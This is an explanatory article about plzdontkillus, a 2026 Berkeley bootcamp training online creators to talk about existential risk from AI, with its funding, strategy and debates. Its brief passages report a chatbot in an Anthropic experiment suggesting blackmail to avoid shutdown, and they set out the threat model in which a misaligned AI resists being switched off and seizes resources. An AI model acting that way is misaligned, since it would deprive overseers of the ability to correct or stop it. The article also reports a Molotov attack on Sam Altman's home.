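# plzdontkillus: the 2026 bootcamp that recruited online creators to talk about AI risk

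## Why AI safety groups began recruiting online creators

plzdontkillus (also written Plz Don't Kill Us, or PDKU) was a month-long residential bootcamp for online creators, meaning people who make videos or posts for an internet audience. It ran in Berkeley, California, in July 2026. Its organisers were Aella, a writer, amateur data scientist and sex worker, and Ronny Fernandez, a writer from the same Bay Area circle. They launched it that April as a charitable project, in the hope that more people would hear that AI might destroy humanity. Nearly 60 creators came, and they lived on site rent-free so long as each of them posted a short video every day. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, paid part of the cost, according to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, an account of the month by a publication that covers AI.

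AI safety groups, which work to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, had spent about ten years talking mainly to officials, academics and engineers. From 2025, several of them also began funding YouTube and TikTok creators. The bootcamp came fairly late in this shift.

### The claim, and who disputes it

The warning is roughly that several companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, but nobody has a dependable way to give such a system the aims its makers intend or to check which aims it ended up with. A system that had the wrong aims and planned better than its makers would have a reason to stop them from switching it off, because it could achieve nothing once it was off. It would have a similar reason to acquire money, computers and access. If it succeeded, people would permanently lose control of events and might not survive.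 The possibility that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future is usually called existential risk from AI.

Some of the people who build AI endorse the warning. In 2023 hundreds of prominent figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites that statement along with Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe and Dario Amodei's of 10 to 25%. Bengio is one of the most cited scientists alive, and Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, has said 10 to 20%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that he also said anyone who offers such a number is "just making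 a wild guess".

Surveys of the wider field give lower figures. In 2023, researchers asked AI scientists how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, as cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The gap implies that a minority gave very high numbers.

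Most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. They say the forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate the complexity of the real world. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* add that speculation about the far future draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* categorised the concerns of nearly 4,000 AI scientists and found that most were concerned with the everyday ways people use AI.

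These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a scientist can put a 5% chance on eventual disaster, see no imminent danger, and worry day to day about biased software. Experts disagree about how much a small or unknown chance of extinction should count, and about how soon the question becomes urgent. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of human control. By September, however, Axios pointed to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, in ways that resembled the feared loss of control.

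### A community with its own language

The people who have warned about AI risk the longest belong to the rationalist community, a network centred on the forum LessWrong and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members highly value explicit reasoning from first principles. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the community's best-known writer. He and his colleague Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. The community usually meets at Lighthaven, a conference campus in a former Berkeley hotel, where plzdontkillus housed its fellows, the people admitted to the programme.

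The AI safety community has developed a vocabulary that outsiders do not understand. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, told a crowd of creators at Lighthaven in early 2026 that ordinary people do not talk about "recursive self-improvement" (AI that builds better AI) or "mesa-optimizers" (trained systems that have picked up goals of their own), and will not understand anyone who does. He had got further by telling strangers in bars and airports that he was an AI researcher and thought everyone might die, which usually started a conversation.

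Ladish's career reflects this change in strategy. He left Anthropic in 2022 and founded a nonprofit, Palisade Research, to study how AI can evade human control. He intended the research for policymakers. A couple of years later, he concluded that there was enough of this research but too few people who could explain it.

### How a stranger's video finds an audience

TikTok, Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts show viewers an endless sequence of short-form videos, which last from a few seconds to a few minutes and come mostly from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Software selects each video by predicting how likely the viewer is to keep watching, like or share it, based on what that viewer and similar viewers have watched before. The companies keep the details secret, but in outline, the software first shows a new video to a small group of people. It then shows the video to larger and larger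 groups as long as people watch to the end, and mostly stops showing it if they swipe away.

When feeds showed people only the accounts they subscribed to, a newcomer with forty followers reached about forty people. In a recommendation feed, the same newcomer can reach millions within days, although almost no clips do. The size of a clip's audience therefore depends less on who posted it than on whether strangers keep watching.

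Because the software matches clips to viewers' existing interests, a clip that looks like AI commentary will go mostly to people who already watch AI commentary. Reaching other viewers requires a creator whose videos already suit a different audience. This partly explains why AI safety groups became interested in people who post about romance novels or make-up.

Packaging also matters a great deal, for long videos as well as short ones. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species covers AI risk for more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz told the creators at Lighthaven that the video flopped, that he then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and that it went on to get 10 million views.

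### From elites to the public

For a decade, wealthy people from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly through nonprofits and grants, to persuade elite institutions that existential risk from AI deserved their attention, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The most influential were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. The money paid to train people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. This strategy was reasonable if a few thousand people would decide how to handle the risk without the wider public.

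By 2025 that looked doubtful, mostly for political reasons. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by staff of the Seismic Foundation, argued that lobbies and officials decide issues that voters rank low. The foundation is a nonprofit run by marketing veterans to raise public concern about AI. Given a strong technology lobby and an American administration friendly to it, the paper predicted that policy would favour speed unless large numbers of people demanded otherwise.

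ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. It argued that preventing superintelligence requires many countries to act together, which takes money, political capital and years of attention. No government will commit these without understanding the danger, it said, and hardly any government or public does. ControlAI (2026) called this lack of understanding the "awareness gap" in its report on its first year or so of campaigning. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, concluded that creators were the way to close the gap, because the public now gets much of its information from them.

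One estimate, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, counted people as aware if they placed AI among their top three threats to human survival. Readers objected that someone could have heard the warning and still think other dangers were more likely, which would make 24% too low. The reply was that few people can name three plausible causes of human extinction, so the undercount should be small.

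Seismic's research pointed to a different problem, which was that people found existential risk less compelling than other concerns about AI. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reported that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. That October, Seismic studied which messages would move people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 1,063 American respondents each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages drawn at random from a pool of 18, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. The pool held three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Jobs scored highest overall,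 children also did very well, and existential risk scored lowest.

The October study measured how much different messages about AI made people want to act, not how worried they were, so press reports that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI are not quite accurate. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people express concern about losing control of AI, level with the figures for relationships and jobs. That concern did not make people want to act, or not as much as a threat to their work or their children did. The method also yields only relative scores, so a message can finish last and still have some effect. The study tested only three messages about extinction, a small sample of what could be said on the subject.

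The paper offers three explanations. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find the scenarios unrealistic, and they engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own experience. All three explanations come from research on other subjects, and the paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. The age breakdown matters for anyone planning to use TikTok, because existential risk ranked fourth of the six themes among 18-to-24-year-olds but last or second to last in most other age groups.

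Later polls are consistent with this. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of 3,008 registered American voters, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, though they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. The term "awareness gap", used in 2025, fit less well by late 2026, when most Americans were concerned about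 the risk but few made it a priority.

AI safety groups drew opposite lessons about what to say. Seismic advised starting with jobs and children, then steering the resulting pressure towards rules that would also help against catastrophe, such as safety testing and independent audits. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit founded in 2014, took a similar approach. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced in February 2026 a campaign of up to $8 million across five states, with advertisements about the dignity of human work. ControlAI, by contrast, talks openly about extinction and deliberately does not soften the message. By then, both FLI and ControlAI were paying creators to deliver their messages.

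### Renting an audience

The quickest way for an AI safety group to use creators is to pay an established channel to make a video for its existing audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer found in April that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views. One paid collaboration in 2025 drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science series SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million, each about two hundred times that total.

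Sponsors and creators negotiate control over the content, and the sponsor can have a large share of it. For one film about AI that keeps getting smarter, Miotti and a writer at the animation channel Rational Animations adapted the script from a text called *The Compendium*, and ControlAI gave extensive feedback over several drafts, as Rational Animations disclosed in *RA x ControlAI video*. Sponsored creators can still disagree with their sponsors. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, said after his paid episode that he leaned towards thinking it silly to believe AI would kill everyone. He wanted his viewers to hear a range of opinions.

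Between December 2024 and January 2026, ControlAI published 14 videos with creators whose channels had more than 20 million subscribers in total, though subscriber counts don't show how many people watched. Over the same period, more than 30,000 people used its online tools to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. These message totals cover the whole public campaign, so they cannot be credited to the videos alone. Public attention was useful to ControlAI because its staff were still briefing lawmakers in person, more than 200 of them in that time, and letters from constituents help in such meetings.

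### Funding creators to make their own work

FLI chose to give grants to creators, who apply with an idea and make the work themselves if FLI funds it. It opened what it calls a digital media accelerator in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by April 2026. The application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month. FLI mainly looks for people who already have a following and would cover AI regularly, and it suggests formats ranging from a daily TikTok news account to a newsletter on research papers.

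The Future of Life Institute (FLI) influences what creators make by choosing what to fund. Since September 2026, according to the public page for its *Digital Media Accelerator* programme, it has given priority to three subjects: the industry's race to replace people, harms and incidents from advanced systems, and the ways humans might lose control. Creators hoping for a grant can see these priorities. FLI also requires grantees to disclose its support in a way that suits their platform. Some of the resulting videos explain how researchers measure AI progress or show existing systems behaving unexpectedly, rather than dwelling on doom, and some of the creators post mostly about other things.

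### Training new ones

Sponsorship and grants both depend on having enough good communicators to pay. Akshyae Singh moved to the Bay Area in 2025 after reading *AI 2027*, a widely shared scenario of runaway AI development. He organised campaigns with AI safety groups, including one that reached more than 2.5 million views through five creators, and became convinced that there were too few talented communicators. He and Austin Chen founded the Frame Fellowship to find and train more (Singh, 2026, *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety*).

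In September 2025, Mox, a San Francisco workspace that later supported Frame, outlined a three-month fellowship for twenty video-makers, reasoning that a dollar spent on AI safety video bought about two hours of attention. Frame's first call for applicants, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered ten people eight weeks in San Francisco with flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production costs covered. More than 150 people applied, and Frame accepted 11. From January to March 2026, they worked with mentors such as Rob Miles, who had been explaining AI safety on YouTube for years.

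The programme paid fellows for their time and let them decide what to make, but 60% of their output during the eight weeks had to concern AI's effects on society. Automation at work counted as much as catastrophe. Janet Oganah, who was born in Kenya and lived most of her adult life in London, posts about AI and jobs to a TikTok audience that is about 70% women, many of them in East Africa and the African diaspora. Few of her viewers would otherwise have heard anything from the Bay Area on the subject. Most of the fellows were themselves new to the field's terms.

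Singh judged the first round a success. By his count, the fellows produced more than 260 pieces of content that drew an estimated 7 million views, and many fellows grew their audiences to between two and twelve times their original size. Mateus De Sousa's average views per video rose from 20,000 to 200,000, and he then found work with Seismic and got a year's funding from FLI. Michael Trazzi organised a protest of more than 200 people outside the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which the *New York Times* and *The Atlantic* covered.

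These figures come from the founder, in a post that also asks for donations. Seven million views over 260 pieces is about 27,000 each, and an average like that usually means a few hits and many pieces with far fewer views. Four or five sponsored videos on the scale of ControlAI's would have matched the total. The case for training creators therefore depends on what they do afterwards. Singh reports that 60% of the fellows left with funding, contracts or partnerships. Much of that support came from FLI, ControlAI, Seismic and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, so it shows that the field thought well of the fellows but not that they had a public following.

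Singh's main lesson was to focus on inputs, above all making more videos and testing more ideas, and let results follow. Frame's fellows had averaged about three pieces a week each. For its second round, from 7 September to 15 November 2026, Frame lengthened the programme to ten weeks and admitted 14 people, several of whom would work for an AI safety group during that time. One was to turn the Center for AI Safety's research into popular videos, and another was to widen the pool of applicants to MATS, which trains researchers, according to Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows*. This makes their role closer to that of a group's communications staff.

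plzdontkillus went the other way, and did not require its fellows to mention AI at all. By Fernandez's account, writing as ratorthodox, in *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, the idea came to Aella while she was consulting for a more conventional organisation that communicates about AI risk. She watched its staff prepare a project, thought their taste and presentation dreadful, and decided that she could do better.

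## The April 2026 launch: terms, mentors and money

Aella described the same frustration in an April interview with the *San Francisco Standard*. She said that a couple of times in the previous year she had watched "nerds" try to explain the danger, and "they don't know how to talk or get the concepts across". CJ the X, a video essayist who has advised MIRI on its communications and became one of the bootcamp's mentors, gave Transformer another origin story. CJ had once ranted at a MIRI retreat, telling attendees that "everyone hates you guys", and heard on arriving in Berkeley that the organisers traced plzdontkillus to that rant. Fernandez estimated that this was "about 40% true".

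The two complaints call for different remedies. Aella thought the experts understood the danger but explained it badly, which better speakers could fix. AI safety advocates seemed to CJ too close to Silicon Valley, and the people running the bootcamp used AI more than anyone else CJ knew, so the public had little reason to tell them apart from the industry they were warning about. A clearer script would not do much to fix that lack of trust. A speaker who was clearly from outside the industry might help with both problems.

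A rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that March gives some idea of what the organisers wanted to get away from. At most a couple of hundred people attended, nearly all of them white and most of them men, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", a curse on the processors that train and run AI models. A passer-by would need some background to understand it.

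Fernandez, writing as ratorthodox, said that he and Aella wanted people who were younger, "more creative, more female, more humanities" and more likely to go viral. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that other AI safety groups had tended to approach science educators or creators who already posted about AI, such as Veritasium, a YouTube science channel with over 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who posts tips on TikTok about using AI.

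### A quiet start

The project opened for applications in mid-April 2026. Fernandez wrote that the planned launch was a few days away when someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The attack was on Friday 10 April, so the launch was probably planned for the following week.

The *Standard* interview was about the only coverage until May, when the musician Grimes promoted the bootcamp in a TikTok video with Aella, according to Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you'd defile a cow*. The article's title refers to a deliberately off-putting question on the application form. The form took about half an hour, included a short video, and asked whether the applicant could stay for the whole month.

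Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten is popular with rationalists, announced the bootcamp in *Open Thread 431* as "the short-form-video arm of our conspiracy". He joked that it presumably wanted cool people, which ruled out his readers. Fernandez told his own readers to apply whether or not they were charismatic.

Aella seems to have been the main draw. Nearly every fellow who spoke to Transformer said they applied because of her. She and Fernandez also made almost all the admissions decisions. Her following is much more varied than LessWrong's but still close to the rationalist community, so the bootcamp probably drew fewer people who were entirely new to AI risk than its aims suggest.

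### What Aella wanted viewers to do

Aella told the *Standard* that her worry about AI was nine out of ten. *Grimes, AI Doom, and a Berkeley Residency*, a commentary on the interview by the agency Winsome Marketing, reports that she was not saving for retirement and had "done a lot of grieving in advance". She compared AI to nuclear weapons in the hands of a few companies, and said their leaders had strong personal incentives not to believe in the threat.

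She hoped viewers would act on the warning instead of just feeling anxious. In particular, she wanted them to call their representatives, so that politicians would understand that the public sees a threat and wants them to take it seriously.

This aim is harder to achieve than awareness. Seismic had found that, of its six themes, existential risk was the least effective at making Americans want to act. The plzdontkillus rules included nothing comparable to ControlAI's online tools for writing to lawmakers, and they did not require fellows' videos to ask viewers to do anything. The organisers could easily count views, but people who watched a video might not go on to call Congress.

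### The offer

On the project's website, Aella and Fernandez offered 31 days of free room and board, a $2,000 stipend, and a chance at $20,000 in prizes, scored in daily categories. In return, each fellow had to post a short-form video of at least 15 seconds every day. Anyone who had not posted by 11:59 pm had to leave the house.

Lighthaven had tried something similar with writers. In 2025 it advertised Inkhaven, which *Open Thread 393* on Alexander's blog described as a residential blogging bootcamp for people who wanted to blog more but struggled with motivation. Living with others who face the same deadline is a fairly direct way to address that problem.

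Another argument for posting videos often is that nobody can reliably predict which clip a recommendation feed will pick up. Each post is another chance to be picked up, and within hours the creator can see whether strangers kept watching. Singh had drawn a similar lesson from Frame, whose fellows averaged about three pieces a week. plzdontkillus more than doubled that pace but asked for much less in each piece. A fellow who did the minimum would finish July with 31 videos totaling less than eight minutes. If 60 people did so, they would make 1,860 videos, about seven times as many pieces as Frame's 11 fellows made in eight weeks.

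Winsome Marketing objected that a daily quota can burn creators out and favours quantity over careful explanation of difficult ideas. Aella responded to the concern about quality in the interview by saying, "We care about accuracy. I would not just accept anybody." Videos also could not be "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel, and Fernandez wrote that the conduct policy would prohibit misleading content and incitement to violence. But these rules only exclude bad videos, and a daily deadline still leaves little time to check a technical claim. A fellow who was new to AI would have had to learn the subject and post about it on the same day.

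Most fellows could avoid that difficulty, because no video had to be about AI.

### Why the videos could be about anything

Early coverage wrongly assumed that fellows had to make content about AI risk. Winsome Marketing described daily videos about existential risk from AI, and Gazetteer SF described a month of content about how AI might kill everyone. The organiser keltan, who also works for MIRI and writes the name in lower case, told Transformer that fellows, too, kept assuming an AI safety programme must want AI safety content, and that the organisers kept telling them to "do silly things" instead.

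One reason was that the organisers thought creators needed room to be themselves if their work was not to feel like AI safety messaging. Tyler Alterman, one of the fellows, had spent the 2010s working professionally in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by evidence and calculation. When a reporter for Transformer asked him what might happen if someone like the pop star Ariana Grande joined the bootcamp, he said it would be jarring and would alienate many of her fans. Feeds may also show a make-up creator's clip about AI first to make-up fans, who may swipe away. The creator needs viewers who will stay for the person even when the subject changes, and has to make ordinary videos first to build that following.

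Fernandez also worried about indoctrinating the fellows. "It's really hard to run a fellowship that's not an indoctrination camp," he told Transformer, and he thought organisers who did not work hard to avoid running one would do so by accident. He did not want fellows to pretend to believe in doom to impress mentors who did. Dropping the subject requirement removed the formal pressure, but Fernandez granted that fellows who thought he or Aella was cool would always have some incentive to agree with them.

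The organisers hoped that a creator with a loyal audience for fashion, for example, would spend a month among people who took AI risk seriously, come to care about it, and start raising it with her viewers because she wanted to. Those viewers would then hear about it from someone they already trusted.

The longest-range hope was that a few fellows would become celebrities, who could then attract others and be friends for AI safety groups to turn to in a crisis. "If we ever need to call on them, then we can," keltan said.

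The plan is coherent but riskier than sponsorship. When ControlAI pays for a video, it knows the video will discuss superintelligence. A plzdontkillus fellow could accept a month's board and the stipend, post 31 jokes and leave without breaking any rules. Whether the money was well spent would then depend on what that person posted over the next year or two, so July's results are a poor test of the idea. Frame's 60% rule was a compromise between the two approaches.

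### The mentors

The best-known mentors were entertainers, including Grimes, CJ the X and the Botez sisters, who became famous for streaming chess. They could teach fellows how to hold the attention of people who had not come to learn anything, a skill AI safety groups lacked. Grimes in particular brought publicity, but also an awkward connection to the industry, because she is a former partner of Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI. She joined the fellows by video call.

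Fernandez also announced two mentors who already made videos about AI safety: Rob Miles, who had mentored at Frame too, and the YouTube channel AI in Context. They were there for their knowledge of the subject and long experience explaining it. Fernandez admired both, but thought their work still mostly reached the sort of people who read LessWrong, largely technical men in their late twenties and early thirties.

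Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and the best-known advocate of the warning that AI could cause human extinction, was on the list. The announced names included no prominent sceptic of existential risk, which is in tension with Fernandez's wish to avoid indoctrination. The organisers did, however, pick fellows with a range of views.

Some of the entertainers also had some connection to MIRI before the bootcamp. CJ had worked with MIRI, and its president had been a guest on a podcast under the Botez name, in an episode called *Nate Soares*.

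### Who paid

Winsome Marketing reported that the organisers set out to raise $800,000 and by spring had about 60% of it, roughly $480,000, through MIRI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The project's website named both among its funders.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, who had helped pay for the decade of efforts to persuade elites. It allocated $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to work on AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Even if the fund had covered plzdontkillus's entire goal, the grant would have been less than 3% of a year's AI funding, so its support suggests a cheap experiment more than a change of strategy. The fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, but it planned to announce the results of its main round in the autumn, after the bootcamp had ended. Money already in place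 by spring must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from one of the fund's preliminary awards, which it calls speculation grants.

MIRI had its own reasons to pay. MIRI (2025) wrote in December that the success of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had given it a chance to push through "a lot of doors that have cracked open". Short videos were an obvious way to reach some of the people who don't read books.

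MIRI was also much closer to the project than a funder usually is. Its founder was a mentor, one of its employees was an organiser, and Aella has publicly described its president, Nate Soares, as her partner, according to Tech Times UK (2026) and the *New York Post*. MIRI's funding is therefore weak evidence of how the plan looked to someone with no stake in it, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's support is somewhat better evidence. MIRI's ties to the project were not improper in a small community where most people know each other, and its support was public.

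Fernandez was more concerned about independence from AI companies. He wrote that he was "quite sure" the project would never take funding from Anthropic. He thought the application form and the organisers' public personas would put a company off and signal that he and Aella were not for sale. Anthropic is a natural company to single out because its chief executive says publicly that AI could end in catastrophe, so it might want to support this sort of work while continuing to build the technology. Fernandez was predicting who would offer money, though, and did not describe a rule against accepting it.

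The bootcamp's reported goal was $800,000, although CJ later called it "another multi-million-dollar thing happening on a compound in California". That was fairly modest for what the organisers proposed. They planned for up to 100 creators, and with all 100 attending, stipends would have taken $200,000 and prizes another $20,000. The remaining $580,000 works out at about $187 per person per day for a bed, meals, staff and everything else, in one of the most expensive parts of the United States.

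### How many came

Nearly 60 creators moved in at the start of July, though Aella and Fernandez had been prepared to take up to 100. The group was more than five times the size of Frame's first. Alexander's notice had promised "several dozen", so the organisers may already have expected fewer than the maximum when he wrote it.

Turnout was close to 60% of the planned maximum, the same proportion as the funds raised by spring. Money may have limited the numbers, but housing and dates are also plausible explanations. Gazetteer SF counted about 60 bedrooms at Lighthaven, so 100 fellows would have had to share. The dates excluded people with fixed commitments in July. One reader asked under Fernandez's essay whether it was worth applying, since graduation fell in the first week of the month and the form seemed to require all 31 days.

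A smaller group saved money on stipends and food, but probably much less on the campus and staff. If the organisers had spent the full $800,000, the cost per fellow would have risen from $8,000 with 100 people to more than $13,000 with 60.

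## The organisers' case for reaching more people with less careful arguments

Fernandez nearly pulled out before applications opened. He had believed since about 2011 that AI might destroy everything he cared about, and he held strict views on how people should make that case in public. In the essay he posted as ratorthodox, he accepted that plzdontkillus would put out less careful arguments, on average, than the established AI safety groups, and tried to explain why he was going ahead anyway. He was speaking for himself and not for Aella, though he reckoned he was about half of the organisation.

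Fernandez is strict because he thinks ethical rules protect people from mistakes they cannot recognise at the time, especially mistakes that look like very good ideas. He therefore tries to choose rules that he would have wanted people on the wrong side of history, such as Nazis, Bolsheviks and American slave owners, to follow. He would have wanted a Bolshevik sure of his cause to engage with opponents who argued in good faith rather than ignore everyone who disagreed, so he prefers to do the same.

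He applied this to his own side by calling people who warn about AI promoters of "a kind of mass moral panic", though he did not mean that the danger was imaginary. The people who campaigned against the game Dungeons & Dragons in the early 1980s were also sure that the danger was real, and a definition of moral panic that exempted anyone who believed in the danger would not have helped them notice their error. He thought that such campaigns and ambitious youth movements both had poor records, and that AI safety was somewhat like both. Even people with a reasonable cause can do damage, as climate activists did when they pressed for nuclear power stations to close. He concluded that people who warn about AI have a special duty to be reasonable, a belief in some tension with his plan to recruit TikTokers.

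### The attack on Altman's home

A few days before the planned launch, the risk of doing damage became much more concrete. According to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), authorities allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a Houston suburb, threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco at about 4 a.m. on Friday 10 April, setting fire to an outer gate. Less than an hour later, they say, he went to OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away, hit the glass doors with a chair, and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

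Police found him with kerosene, incendiary devices and a document headed "Your Last Warning", according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Prosecutors say he used the document to urge others to kill the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, and that it listed names and addresses. He also wrote of "our impending extinction".

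California prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and federal prosecutors brought firearms and explosives charges. Newsday reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty to the state charges. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

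The suspect had limited contact with people who worry about AI. About two years earlier, he had joined the public Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. He had posted 34 messages there, according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). PauseAI said that none contained an explicit call to violence and that it had flagged one as "ambiguous". A CNN report carried by KRDO said he had also talked to the hosts of an AI podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that a Substack account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

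Early that Sunday, police investigating reports of gunfire near Altman's home arrested two people. Shapiro (2026) wrote in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* that it was unclear whether they had deliberately targeted the house. An OpenAI spokesperson said the incident had nothing to do with Altman, according to The Next Web (2026). Fernandez had written of "at least one and possibly two acts of political violence", but given this evidence it is safer to count only one.

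Fernandez condemned the violence on moral grounds. He was also troubled that Friday's attacker seemed to hold ideas quite similar to the ones Fernandez was about to promote. He told Aella that he needed time to think and might try to talk her out of the project too. He then spent eight hours thinking it over.

### The simple argument

He decided to go ahead. He began by arguing that the world is racing to build superintelligence in a "wildly irresponsible way", that this could harm every living being and all those who might have lived later, and that, all else equal, it is better for more people to know this.

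The claim about the race contains most of what people dispute about AI risk, and Fernandez said in a footnote that he would not argue for it there. A reader who thinks that superintelligence is remote, or that the companies are being careful enough, has little reason to follow the argument further. Anyone who accepts the danger will find it hard to deny that everyone is exposed to it.

The claim about knowledge should appeal even to people who think the danger is fairly small. If a chemical plant had a 5% chance of exploding, the people living next to it would want to know, and most of us would think they were entitled to. But they would also want the figure to be roughly right and to be told if many engineers disputed it, and they would be entitled to that too.

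The simple argument also holds only "all else equal", and all else is not equal if the bootcamp spreads the news by lowering the quality of the arguments. The argument therefore gives good grounds for telling people about AI risk, but it doesn't show whether the bootcamp was a good way to do it.

### Should simple arguments win?

Fernandez knew there were objections, and he had a general reason for discounting them. Partly inspired by someone else's tweet, he proposed a "general anti galaxy brained principle", using internet slang for reasoning so elaborate that it has lost touch with common sense. Under this principle, an elaborate argument against doing something must be exceptionally strong to outweigh a simple argument for it. The principle does not apply when the argument for doing it is also elaborate.

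This reasoning has some merit. If an argument has eight independent steps, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all eight are right is about 43%. With two steps it is 81%. Clever people are also good at constructing long arguments for what they already want to do, so a complicated case for keeping the public uninformed deserves some suspicion.

It is hard to tell which argument is the simpler one. Fernandez's looks short because a single premise contains several contested claims about how AI systems acquire aims, what they would do to achieve them, and why the companies can't prevent this. The objection he called galaxy-brained takes one sentence: people who keep hearing poor arguments for a view tend to think less of it. A critic could also say that "don't frighten people with weak arguments" is the simple rule, and that it takes a clever theory to justify breaking it.

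The principle also does badly by Fernandez's own standard, that a good rule should restrain people who turn out to be wrong. Campaigners against Dungeons & Dragons also had a simple argument, that the game was driving teenagers to suicide and parents should know. To answer them, a sceptic had to explain how many teenagers played the game, how many would have killed themselves anyway, and why a few terrible stories proved little. A campaigner who followed the anti-galaxy-brained principle could have dismissed this explanation and carried on.

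The principle is a sound reason for giving less weight to long chains of guesses, but here it is mostly a convenient way to dismiss the objections to plzdontkillus. Fernandez did not base his decision on it in the end, and wrote that thinking explicitly about a trade-off had convinced him.

### Reach against care

Fernandez imagined every possible piece of content as a point on a graph. The vertical axis shows how careful the content's reasoning is, or how much better or worse it leaves the viewer's thinking. The horizontal axis shows its reach, with each viewer weighted by how much they now add to the political will to do something about the race.

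Some points represent bad videos, such as a dull one full of mistakes, that their makers could improve in both reach and care at once. The best achievable points form a curve that slopes down from the top left to the bottom right. A creator who is already on the curve can gain reach or care only by giving up some of the other.

A flawless technical paper with forty readers would sit near the top left, and a clip that millions of people share and that leaves them believing nonsense would sit near the bottom right. Fernandez thought everyone should be able to reject both extremes, and simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose the good a video does is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by the average benefit to each. Even an excellent video then does almost no good if hardly anyone watches it. If a video leaves people worse off, the benefit is negative, and a larger audience increases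 the harm.

He placed Rob Miles and AI in Context "solidly somewhere in the middle". He was aiming further to the right.

Two invented videos illustrate this. In the first, a presenter spends eight minutes explaining how a trained system can end up with aims that nobody chose, mentions the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI scientists, and explains why many experts reject the whole scenario. Twenty thousand people watch, and 1 in 50, or 400 people, come away wanting the government to act. In the second, a make-up artist says while doing her eyeliner that the people building AI admit it could kill everyone and are building it anyway. Two million people watch, and 1 in 1,000, or 2,000 people, come away wanting government action.

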